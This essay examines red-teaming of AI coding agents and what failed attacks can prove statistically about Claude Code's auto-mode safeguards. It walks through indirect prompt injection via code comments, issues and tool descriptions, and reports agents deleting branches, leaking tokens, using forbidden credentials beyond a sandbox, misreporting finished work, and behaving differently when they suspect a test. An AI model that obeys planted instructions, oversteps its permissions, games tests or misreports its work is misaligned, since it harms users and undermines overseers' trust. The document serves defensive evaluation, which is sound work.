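# Red-teaming AI coding agents, and how far it can support a claim that every known attack is mitigated

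## Coding agents, hostile inputs and the claim of complete mitigation

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code, run commands and use other tools over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A programmer asks the agent to do something, such as fix a failing test, and it works for minutes or hours with little further help. Much of what it reads in that time comes from other people, such as strangers who file bug reports, maintainers of the packages a project depends on, and owners of web pages. Any of them can write text meant to make the agent act against its user's interests.

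Developers look for this weakness by red-teaming. They, or testers they hire, build adversarial environments, which are test repositories, websites or tool sets in which an attacker wrote some of the content. They then watch what the agent does. When an attack works, the developer changes the product and the testers try again. After many rounds, some people who build these products have said that nearly every attack is now mitigated. To judge that claim, readers need to know something about how an agent works and how a line of text in a file can steer it.

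### The agent loop

An agent runs in a cycle. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the model evaluates the prompt, calls a tool, receives the result, and repeats until the task is complete. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies the tools, permissions and safeguards. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Code is asked to fix failing tests. It might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model picks each step based on what the last tool call returned, so the order isn't fixed in advance. It can run any command that the user could type into a terminal, so a bad choice can do harm far outside the project.

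Everything the model works from is in its context window. In Claude Code, this window holds the conversation with the user, file contents, command output, standing project instructions, notes from earlier sessions and the harness's own instructions. External tool servers add their names and instructions to it.

This mixture of instructions and data makes the agent vulnerable. A conventional program can pass a customer's name to a database as pure data, and the database will never execute it, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions. The harness can label each piece of text with its origin, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's, but the label is just more input to the model. The same learned computation interprets a sentence and determines whether the model acts on it.

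A developer also cannot forbid the agent to follow all instructions it finds in files, because many are legitimate, such as build steps in a README, style rules in a contributor guide, and project files that teams write specifically for agents. The agent has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow. Training improves that judgement but does not make it certain, and Anthropic tells its users that "no system is completely immune to all attacks".

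A harmless invented example shows how text in a file can lead an agent to act. Mara asks her agent to fix a calendar that skips 29 February. Some weeks earlier, a stranger contributing to the same open-source project left a comment in the date-handling file instructing automated assistants that edit the file to also change the first line of the README to "Ahoy". When the agent finds and opens the file, the harness copies all of it, including the comment, into the context window. The model now has two requests, and the stranger's looks like a project convention. If the model treats it as one, its next tool calls fix the leap-year bug, edit the README and run the tests. The tests pass, and Mara gets a working calendar and a change to the README that she didn't ask for.

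Security researchers call what the stranger did indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user. The stranger did this without breaking into Mara's computer or exploiting a fault in the harness, which worked as designed. Someone with worse intentions could put a more harmful request in the same place.

### Where attackers write, and what they want

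Attackers can put malicious instructions in many places besides source code comments. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or feature request) on a public project, and agents routinely read issues to find out what to fix. Software Mansion, a software company, lists a case from May 2025 in which a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to fetch data from private repositories and leak it through a pull request (a proposed change) that the agent opened automatically.

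Dependencies are harder to vet, because a project may pull in hundreds of packages by people its owner has never heard of, each with documentation that an agent may read. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, doubts that any approval system could protect against malicious third-party packages. Web pages can also carry hostile input whenever the agent looks something up. So can tool descriptions, because the model reads them to learn what a tool does. Whoever runs the tool's server can therefore send text to the model before the agent has used the tool.

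Some configuration files control the agent itself. Anthropic keeps a list of protected paths, including version-control settings, shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings, and applies special rules to attempts to write to them. Claude Code also ignores a project's settings file if the file would start a session in one of the two modes with the fewest prompts. Without that restriction, the author of a hostile repository could choose which safeguards apply when other people's agents read it.

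Even more people can address an agent that sits in a team's chat. In a transcript published by Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar gives the example of a feedback channel where customers post comments and a bot reads them. Every customer can then address the bot.

Attackers mostly want to steal secrets, such as passwords, access tokens and private source code, or to have the agent run their program on the developer's machine, which gives them a foothold for further attacks. They may also want to corrupt the patch, so that the user ships code with a weakness to customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds financial fraud and credential phishing, which an outside tester included among its attack scenarios. Corrupting a patch differs from the other attacks because the agent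 need not do anything that looks forbidden. It edits code, as it was asked to, and the harm comes later, when someone accepts the change.

### Harm with no attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log: one agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, where the agent is trying to help but does something the user would not have approved.

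The same article distinguishes four problems: overeagerness; honest mistakes, in which the agent takes a shared resource for a disposable one; prompt injection; and misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice. Its remedy for all four is to block the action, but it tuned the blocking to overeagerness and honest mistakes because its internal testing had produced examples of those.

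An agent's good record on accidents is little evidence of how well it will withstand attacks. If it wrongly deletes something in one session out of ten thousand, a developer can estimate that rate from ordinary use and expect roughly the same rate next month. But an attacker can search for the one input in ten thousand that defeats a safeguard, then use it every time. Willison treats accidents and attacks as separate problems and worries more about prompt injection.

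### Manual approval, bypass and auto mode

Claude Code lets its user choose how much the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation, manual mode pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. This may be safe for an attentive user, but people see dozens of prompts and stop reading them. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of the prompts.

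Bypass mode, which programmers nickname "YOLO mode", removes the prompts and nearly all the checks. Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated environments, such as containers without internet access, and states that it gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions.

Auto mode puts a second model in the user's place. Anthropic's staff began using it in January 2026, and Anthropic released it to the public on 24 March. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode, so a claim about auto mode concerns most people who use the program.

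Anthropic outlines two layers of defense. The input layer is a probe that scans the results of tool calls before the agent's model receives them. When a file or web page looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe still lets the content through but attaches a warning to the agent to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

The output layer is a classifier, a separate language model that approves or blocks actions before they run. Claude Code lets file reads and searches proceed without this check. It also exempts edits to ordinary files inside the project, because a person can review those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, tuned towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, it reasons through the case at length before deciding.

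The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving an action, and the tool results because that is where hostile text comes in. The classifier then compares the action with a list of things to block (destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security settings, skipping review) and with what the user authorised. A push to GitHub therefore goes ahead if the user wrote "push this to GitHub", but the classifier should stop it if the user wrote "don't push".

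When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the human again.

In Mara's case, the probe might flag the comment, and her agent's model might ignore the comment even if the probe missed it. If the comment requested something more serious, such as an action that needed a network connection, the attack would succeed only if the classifier also accepted the action as something Mara wanted. Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is significantly harder than getting past either one. The design makes this plausible, but how much harder it is depends on how often both layers fail on the same attack, which only testing can show. The documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

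### What Wu said

*Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026) is an on-stage discussion from the AI Engineer World's Fair, an industry conference, in July 2026. Cat Wu is head of product for Claude Code. Simon Willison, who asked the questions, developed the data tool Datasette and writes often about prompt injection. Wu said that Anthropic commissioned outside testers to build environments with prompt injections and malicious inputs, and to make sure auto mode let none of them through.

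Willison then asked what Anthropic tells its own staff about running Claude Code safely, and said he still mostly used bypass mode and felt guilty about it. Wu recommended auto mode, which she said almost everyone at Anthropic used. She said the company had thousands of evals (automated tests of a model's behaviour), had hired many red-teamers to trick Claude Code into bad actions, and had mitigated every issue they found. She added that it would publish some evals in the coming weeks, "but we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

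"That is a big claim," said Willison.

Wu promised to share the evals so that others could assess them, then narrowed her earlier claim. She said that auto mode "doesn't catch 100% of things" and that claiming it did would be far too strong. For the main categories of risk, such as prompt injection and data exfiltration (sending private data to outsiders), she said "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer".

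It would be unfair to hold her to the boldest sentence alone, because she was speaking off the cuff, trailed off after the word "attack" in the verbatim transcript, and corrected herself within a minute. In that minute she made three statements that need different evidence. One is that Anthropic fixed everything its testers reported, which the company can check against its records because the list is finite. Another is that it has mitigated nearly every attack. This covers everything an attacker might do, so it follows from the list only if the testers found nearly all of the possible attacks. The third is that auto mode carries less risk than an average reviewer, which could be true even if attacks still succeed regularly, as long as they succeed more often against people.

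The comparison was also stronger than the one made in the spring. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, promised only less risk than skipping all permissions. In its engineering article, Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode was "arguably" a regression for someone who approves every action carefully. Wu's average reviewer falls somewhere between a user who checks nothing and one who checks everything, and that position has to be measured.

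A few minutes later, Shihipar set a higher standard than Wu had, saying that auto mode "has to be basically flawless" for Claude to work over long periods.

When Anthropic published its test results on 7 August, it acknowledged that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Willison replied that he would like to see more independent confirmation.

### Four questions inside the claim

The claim that every known attack is mitigated is ambiguous about who knows of the attacks, which attacks count as the same one, what counts as mitigation, and which version and settings of the product it covers.

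Wu's firmest statement covers the attacks that hired testers found and reported to Anthropic. Outside researchers and criminals may know of others, and some attacks have not been thought of yet. A developer that had never tested its product could truthfully report that it had mitigated every attack it knew of, so such a statement is only as informative as the search behind it. One partial remedy is a held-out set, a collection of test attacks that the people improving the defence have not seen.

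Counting attacks is hard because it is unclear when a variation is a new attack. Suppose Anthropic learns of the comment in Mara's repository and makes sure that Claude Code never follows it again. The stranger could reword the comment, move it to an issue, or ask for something other than a greeting. If each wording counts separately, a developer can mitigate thousands of attacks and still show very little. If "instructions hidden in repository text" is a single attack class, no list of fixed examples covers it. Wu's two categories also overlap, because prompt injection is a route and data exfiltration is a goal. An injected agent may leak data, but so may an overeager one. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that set out to share a script through a public code-sharing site with no attacker involved.

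"Mitigated" can mean that the attack never succeeds, that it succeeds less often, or that it does less damage when it succeeds. Claude Code's safeguards differ in which of these they aim for. The probe's warning lowers the chance that hostile text takes over the model. The classifier can stop the resulting action if the text does take over. Credential injection, which Wu described in the same session, limits the damage. A user's agent can make requests to a monitoring service without holding the password, because the surrounding system adds it to outgoing requests. If the model obeys an attacker but the classifier blocks the theft, one tester could count the run as a successful attack and another as a failed one. A sandbox, which limits the files, networks and credentials that a process can reach, creates the same ambiguity.

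The product keeps changing. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6; it now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and users can substitute another model. The list of blocked actions has grown from release to release. Users and administrators can add trusted domains, storage and services, and can write exceptions. The outside tests of prompt injection that Anthropic published in August used version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, while the current documentation already describes features that require 2.1.311. Anthropic also noted that its competitor OpenAI had updated Codex's approval system the week before, which could change the results. Changes may well make an agent safer, but someone running a later release with a longer list of trusted services is not using quite the same system that the testers attacked.

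## What a run of failed attacks can prove

Testers can report only on the attacks they tried, so a claim that nearly every attack is mitigated goes beyond their results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about software around 1970, when he wrote that programmers can use testing to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out exceptions. If a function accepts only a few possible inputs, a programmer can try them all, and a passing test does show that the program handles the input tested.

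Even for inputs that have been tested, the results prove less about a coding agent than about a conventional program. A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent may ignore a hostile comment nine times and follow it the tenth. One failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the same attack will always fail. Testers have to describe an attack by its probability of success, and they can use statistics to put an upper limit on that probability.

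### The rule of three

Suppose testers make n attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so it solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommended it to their fellow surgeons, who might otherwise read a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is safe. They credited the rule to the statistician Hanley and restricted it to samples larger than 30.

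A hundred attacks with no successes give an upper bound of 3% on the attack success rate, and a thousand give 0.3%. An outside evaluation with no successes in 720 attempts gives a bound of about 0.4%. Testers would need three million failures, with no successes, to lower the bound to one in a million.

The true rate may be anywhere below the upper bound, including zero. 95% confidence means that, across many campaigns, bounds calculated this way will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To get a probability for one agent, an analyst has to start with a prior belief about how vulnerable such agents are and update it with the results.

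*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using an informative prior openly, and warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can mislead in later calculations. Suppose a company is choosing between two agents, one that survived 1,000 attacks and another that survived 100. If it enters the upper bounds, 0.3% and 3%, as the attack success rates, the first agent looks ten times safer, even though neither has failed and the bounds differ only because the first was tested more. However, people disagree about priors. Someone who has watched adaptive attackers break earlier defences will start from a higher attack success rate than the engineers who built this one.

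### Ten runs of the same scenario

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in a campaign. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and run each ten times, and all 1,000 attacks fail. If every run is independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.3%. If all ten runs of a scenario always agree, the last nine add no information, so there are in effect only 100 attempts and the bound is about 3%.

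Most real campaigns lie in between. Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective sample size when observations come in groups:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. r is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if the runs always have the same result. Statisticians derived the formula for the precision of an average, so it is only an approximation when used in the rule of three, but it gives the right answer when r is 0 or 1.

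| Correlation r | Effective attempts out of 1,000 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 357 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A campaign with no successful attacks cannot show which row applies. An analyst estimates r by checking whether successes bunch together in a few scenarios or spread evenly across all of them, and 1,000 failed attacks look the same whatever r is. The analyst could use the r from tests of an older version in which some attacks succeeded, but that assumes the fixes did not change how successes bunch together. The cautious course is to count scenarios and claim 3%.

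Even that may be generous. If one tester wrote forty of the scenarios by changing the file names in a single template, the agent may well resist all forty or fail all forty. A developer who wants a tighter bound gains more from testing a new scenario than from rerunning an old one.

Repeated runs have another use, though. They can expose an attack that works only occasionally, which a single run would probably miss.

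### Persistence, and the scenario behind the average

A run of 1,000 failed attacks is compatible with a true success rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who makes k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt. This probability passes 50% after roughly 350 attempts and reaches about 86% after 1,000.

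An attacker who plants an instruction in a popular package gets a new attempt, with no extra work, whenever another user's agent reads it. But maintainers may notice the text and delete it, and auto mode brings in the human after repeated blocks. Such measures limit k, the number of attempts. A developer who reports only p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, leaves out how many attempts an attacker can make, which users also need to know.

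A developer who claims the 0.3% bound by treating ten runs of a scenario as independent also has to accept that an attacker gains by repeating an attack. If the runs always give the same result, the attacker gains nothing by repeating it, but the bound is then 3%.

So far every attempt has had the same chance of success. Suppose instead that attacks succeed 20% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. The average success rate is again 0.2%. An attacker who picks a scenario at random for each of ten attempts has about a 2% chance of at least one success, while one who knows the weak scenario and tries it ten times has about an 89% chance.

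This unevenness also makes a campaign more likely to record no successful attacks. Suppose testers draw 100 scenarios from a large pool with this one-in-100 weakness and run each ten times. They may not draw a weak scenario, or they may draw one and see the attack fail all ten times. About 41% of such campaigns would record no success, compared with about 14% if the testers used a new scenario for each of the 1,000 runs.

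An average is therefore a fair guide to the risk from accidents but not from attackers, who look for a scenario where the agent is weak. Results are more useful if testers report each scenario separately and state in how many the attack succeeded at least once in ten runs. Neither measure covers scenarios missing from the pool.

### Classes that nobody has seen

If some attacks have succeeded, the Good-Turing estimate can indicate how much is still missing. It approximates the chance that the next successful attack will belong to a class not seen before, and is calculated by dividing the number of classes seen exactly once by the number of successes observed. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked it out during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher.

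Suppose testers record 40 successful attacks and sort them by route. Sixteen came through issues, eleven through web pages, six through package documentation and three through tool descriptions. Four other routes worked once each. Dividing those four single successes by the total gives an estimate of 4/40, so about one in ten further successes should come by a new route.

We can see why this works by removing one of the 40 successes and checking whether its route appears among the other 39. It is missing only if the removed success was one of the four whose route no other success used. Repeating this for each success produces a "new" route 4 times out of 40.

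The 10% is a share of successes. If the 40 successes took 8,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds by a new route is only 4 in 8,000, or 0.05%. The estimate also covers all the unseen routes together, so it could be the same whether the testers missed one fairly common route or a thousand rare ones. It doesn't measure how much damage any of them would do.

The estimate also depends on how the testers define the classes. If they count everything in a repository or on the web as "hostile text", there may be no classes seen only once, which would make the estimate zero. If they count every wording as its own class, each of the 40 successes is the only one in its class and the estimate is 100%. Testers therefore need to define the classes before they see the results, so that they can't pick definitions that give the estimate they want.

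When every attack in a campaign fails, there are no successes from which to estimate the chance that a later attack will succeed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) addresses this problem for conventional software by treating a test campaign like an ecologist's survey of species. It deals with fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs and feeds them to the software under test. Each input is like a captured insect, and the path it takes through the code is its species. An input that crashes the program counts as a different species from one that takes the same path without crashing. If no input has caused a crash so far, one that does would be a new species, so the chance that the next input is a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash.

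Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library. After twelve hours it had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the code had turned up only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After a day the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million. After a week the fuzzer had caused no crashes and had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths within its reach. Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme reported reasonably low bias and high precision for the estimates he tested.

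Testers could try something similar with coding agents by sorting every run by what the agent did, for example by the sequence of tools it called, and counting the behaviours that appeared only once. If these were still turning up steadily after 1,000 failed attacks, the testers would have reason to distrust the clean record. The method would need consistent sorting, which is harder for agent behaviour than for paths through compiled code because an agent can phrase the same command in many ways.

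*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) limits its guarantees to failures that the test can recognise and inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find an Android bug that a low battery triggers. Likewise, if a red team never writes hostile tool descriptions, its failed attacks are not evidence that the agent can resist such descriptions. A red team that checks only for stolen secrets will also count a run as safe when the agent has written a vulnerability into the user's code.

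### Why the estimate fails when attackers choose

Good-Turing assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the discovery of knowledge by AI systems, explicitly limits the estimate to another sample from the current generator, the process that produced the samples so far. If the generator is replaced, the old count of singletons no longer applies. A larger sample doesn't always make the estimate reliable, either. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can keep its error small relative to the true unseen share for every possible distribution.

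People who attack software change their behaviour as they learn, and so do most modern fuzzers, which build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Researchers call the resulting error in forecasts adaptive bias. In Böhme's own example, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the library's statements ten minutes into the campaign, and his method forecast 71.7% at fifteen minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, a jump he attributed to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling. Most of his later forecasts were accurate to within a percentage point.

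Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz analysed the bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). When a fuzzer uses feedback, its probability of finding a particular error rises as the campaign goes on, so finding no errors on the first day is weaker evidence about the second than the standard formula implies. They proposed new estimators to correct for this, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still say that adaptive bias prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach.

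Fuzzing researchers know how their fuzzer adapts and can rerun it, but nobody has a known, repeatable rule for how human attackers adapt. In the invented campaign with 40 successes, suppose the testers earn a bonus for each success and repeat their favourite issue-based attack until they have 200 more. The estimate falls from 4/40 to 4/240, or under 2%, although nobody has looked for new routes. A different attacker might read the list of eight known routes and avoid them all, so every success would come by a new route, whatever the estimate was.

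Fixes also change the distribution of successful attacks. Once the developer has blocked the common routes, any attack that still succeeds uses one of the remaining routes, which the earlier successes no longer represent. So a developer can't simply pool results from before and after a fix to get a larger sample.

### What reliability engineers found

Engineers who certify aircraft faced a milder version of this problem, with no attacker involved. Their target was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate reliability close to that target. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once every ten billion hours, so testing a single copy would take over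 a million years to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

They also considered finding and fixing bugs one at a time, then extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

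Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for a time t0 without failing should give it a probability of t0/(t0 + t) of surviving a further time t. After a thousand hours without failure, the observer should therefore give the program even odds of surviving another thousand. By the same reasoning, after 1,000 failed red-team attacks, an observer with no other information should give roughly even odds that the next 1,000 from the same source will include a success.

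Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in fixing bugs. In test data from a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers find and fix the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In data the two cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fault that rare barely affects reliability unless an attacker works out what triggers it.

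When a developer says that it has fixed every reported attack, the fixes themselves may have introduced new faults. The only evidence that they haven't is a further period of running without failures. Tests of the old version count towards that period only if there is an argument that the rest of the system stayed the same.

If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, their failure rates multiply, and only one attack in 10,000 gets through both. If the same attacks defeat both safeguards, one in 100 does. Butler and Finelli examined whether failure rates can be multiplied this way for aircraft that run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. When run on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood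 and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

Not seeing two versions fail together is weak evidence that they never do. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million. Engineers could test for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the versions fail independently. Their estimate of the joint failure rate would then be several hundred times too low. The same caution applies to Claude Code's probe and classifier.

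Developers of coding agents avoid one of the limits that aircraft engineers faced, because they can run thousands of copies at once. At five minutes a run, 1,000 copies could complete three million attempts in under eleven days, enough for a bound of one in a million if the attempts were independent. But if those runs were built from 100 scenarios, they could in the worst case count as only 100 attempts, so the main constraint is the number of scenarios that differ in ways that affect the agent's behavior.

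### Bounded claims

Even so, engineers kept using statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry allowed designers to assume no better than a one-in-10,000 chance of failure per demand for safety-critical software. Plants then needed separate safety mechanisms to make up the difference. By the rule of three, a test to support that figure needs about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible. Butler and Finelli were also pessimistic only about extreme reliability, and thought that experiments could answer questions about systems with low or moderate reliability.

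Red-teaming can measure attack success rates of a fraction of a percent. The defensible claim is therefore that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of attacks produced by a stated process succeed against a stated version with stated settings. Böhme proposed something similar for security certificates, which would include a statistical guarantee and the conditions under which it holds. The assessor would estimate the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a fuzzer no more efficient than the assessor's, finds a vulnerability that the assessor missed.

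That guarantee doesn't cover attackers with larger budgets or better tools, so users who are most concerned about those attackers need a different kind of evidence. A bounded claim also becomes less reliable over time, because next year's attackers may have tools that this year's testers lacked.

Still, a bounded claim helps people compare two releases, since testers can attack both with the same process, and it helps a developer notice when an update has made the agent more vulnerable to attack. It is also easier to disprove than a claim about "pretty much every attack". If a developer claims a success rate below 0.3% and publishes its process for generating attacks, an outsider can use that process to generate 1,000 new scenarios and run each once. If the claim were true, nine or more attacks would succeed in fewer than one in 200 such tests, so nine successes would be good grounds to reject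 it.

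## Developers' own red-team campaigns

A bound such as 0.3% applies only to attacks from a stated process, and the developer designed that process for most published figures. A red-team campaign is an organised attempt to make a system fail, with a stated target, attacker and success test. Before the first attack runs, its designers make several choices that can each raise or lower the attack success rate they report.

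A developer might want to test its agent against a more harmful version of the comment in Mara's repository, written to steal an access token.

### From threat model to budget

The testers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker controls and knows, and what counts as success. Here the attacker can write one comment in one source file, knows which agent Mara uses but not what she will ask it to do, and succeeds if her token reaches an outside server. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), an article about a model that the company trained to attack other models, describes attackers who might instead control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. An agent that resists attacks through one of these routes may still be vulnerable to attacks through another.

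The testers also need a realistic task, such as the leap-year bug in a repository with a plausible history and working tests. It should be possible to complete the task safely, because otherwise the agent can stay safe only by giving up. Realism matters more as models get better at noticing tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two models that Anthropic released in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rate will be too low.

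Next, the testers place the attack where the agent is likely to read it. If the agent fixes the bug without opening the file that contains the hostile comment, the run doesn't test whether it would obey the comment. Suppose 1,000 attacks all fail, but the agent opened the file in only 400 runs. The 95% upper bound on the success rate of attacks the agent reads is then 0.75%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000 runs. Testers can avoid this error by logging whether the hostile text entered the context window.

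Developers also have to decide who writes the attacks, whether the attacker can see how the agent responds, and how many attempts to allow. The number of attempts can greatly change the measured success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured 63% is far below 99%, which suggests that the model was much weaker in some scenarios than in others, and that repeated attempts helped little where it was stronger.

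### Scoring what the agent did

To test whether an attack can steal a token, the testers can plant a decoy token that grants no access and run a server that records every connection. After each run, a script lists the changed files, checks whether any process read the decoy, and searches the network log for it. An agent that read the decoy but didn't send it has failed only part of the test, so the testers should decide beforehand whether that counts as a successful attack.

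Anthropic used a similar check to test whether agents overreach when no attacker is involved. It put forbidden credentials and files outside a deliberately weakened sandbox and checked whether the agent used them, so nobody had to interpret what the agent wrote about its intentions. In most of the more than 1,800 scenarios, an agent could complete the task only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used the forbidden items in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

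An agent's final message is a poor substitute for such records. The agent might tell Mara that it fixed the calendar but leave out the upload, or report that it ignored a suspicious comment after an earlier command had already sent the token. Agents also misreport their work without any attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September model, includes a test that counts misleading final reports in coding tasks, such as false claims to have completed or verified something. On tasks chosen to provoke such claims, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning effort.

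Some attacks leave no obvious trace for a script to find. If an attacker wants the agent to write a subtle weakness into the patch, someone has to read the code, and with thousands of runs that someone is usually another language model acting as judge. The judge makes mistakes of its own. Let p be the true attack success rate, m the share of successful attacks that the judge misses, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. The reported rate is then

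p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose 0.2% of attacks succeed, and the judge misses 10% of the successes and wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. The reported success rate is then about 1.2%, six times the true rate, because nearly all the attacks failed, so there were many chances for false alarms.

People can correct this with little effort by reviewing every reported success, about 12 cases in 1,000. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the other 988. If reviewers read 300 of those and find no missed successes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% of the unflagged runs, which is five times the rate the testers are trying to measure. If a judge never recognises a certain kind of weakness, the measured rate for it will be zero however many runs there are. Taking a vote among several judges reduces random errors but not errors the judges share. A judge that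 reads the whole transcript also reads the attacker's text, which may influence its verdict.

Control runs, which use the same task without the attack, show how often the agent does harm anyway. If it uploads the token in 1% of control runs and 3% of attacked runs, the attack accounts for only about two of those three percentage points. Control runs also show when a defence works by making the agent useless, since an agent that refuses to edit files will never follow a comment in one. OpenAI makes this point about its own models, and says it checked GPT-5.6 for lost capabilities and needless refusals and found ordinary capabilities unaffected.

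### Fixed attacks and new ones

When an attack succeeds, the developer may retrain the model, change the harness or tighten the approval rules. Testers then repeat the attack, preferably many times. If the fix holds, the developer adds the attack to a permanent suite of regression tests, which are run on each release to check whether old failures have come back.

A product will pass almost every test in a suite built this way, because the developer adds each test after fixing the problem, and it would do so even if testers were finding a new successful attack every day. Wu said that Anthropic had thousands of evals and had mitigated every issue its red-teamers found. Both statements could be true of a product with many undiscovered weaknesses. To judge how many remain, a reader would need to know how many new attacks succeeded in the latest round, how much effort the testers put in, and whether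 successful attacks were becoming harder to find.

The number of tests can also be misleading. A developer could write the token-stealing comment in 50 wordings, put each in six types of file and copy every file into ten repositories, which makes 3,000 tests of a single request. A table of tests by route, goal and task would be more informative than the total.

Attacks developed against older models also make newer models look safer by comparison. Suppose two models each fall to a different 5% of all attacks. If testers build a benchmark only from attacks that beat the older model, the older model will fail nearly all of it and the newer one perhaps 5%, although neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts users write to get a model past its refusals. The tests use a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI's attacker models wrote to defeat earlier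 GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do worse.

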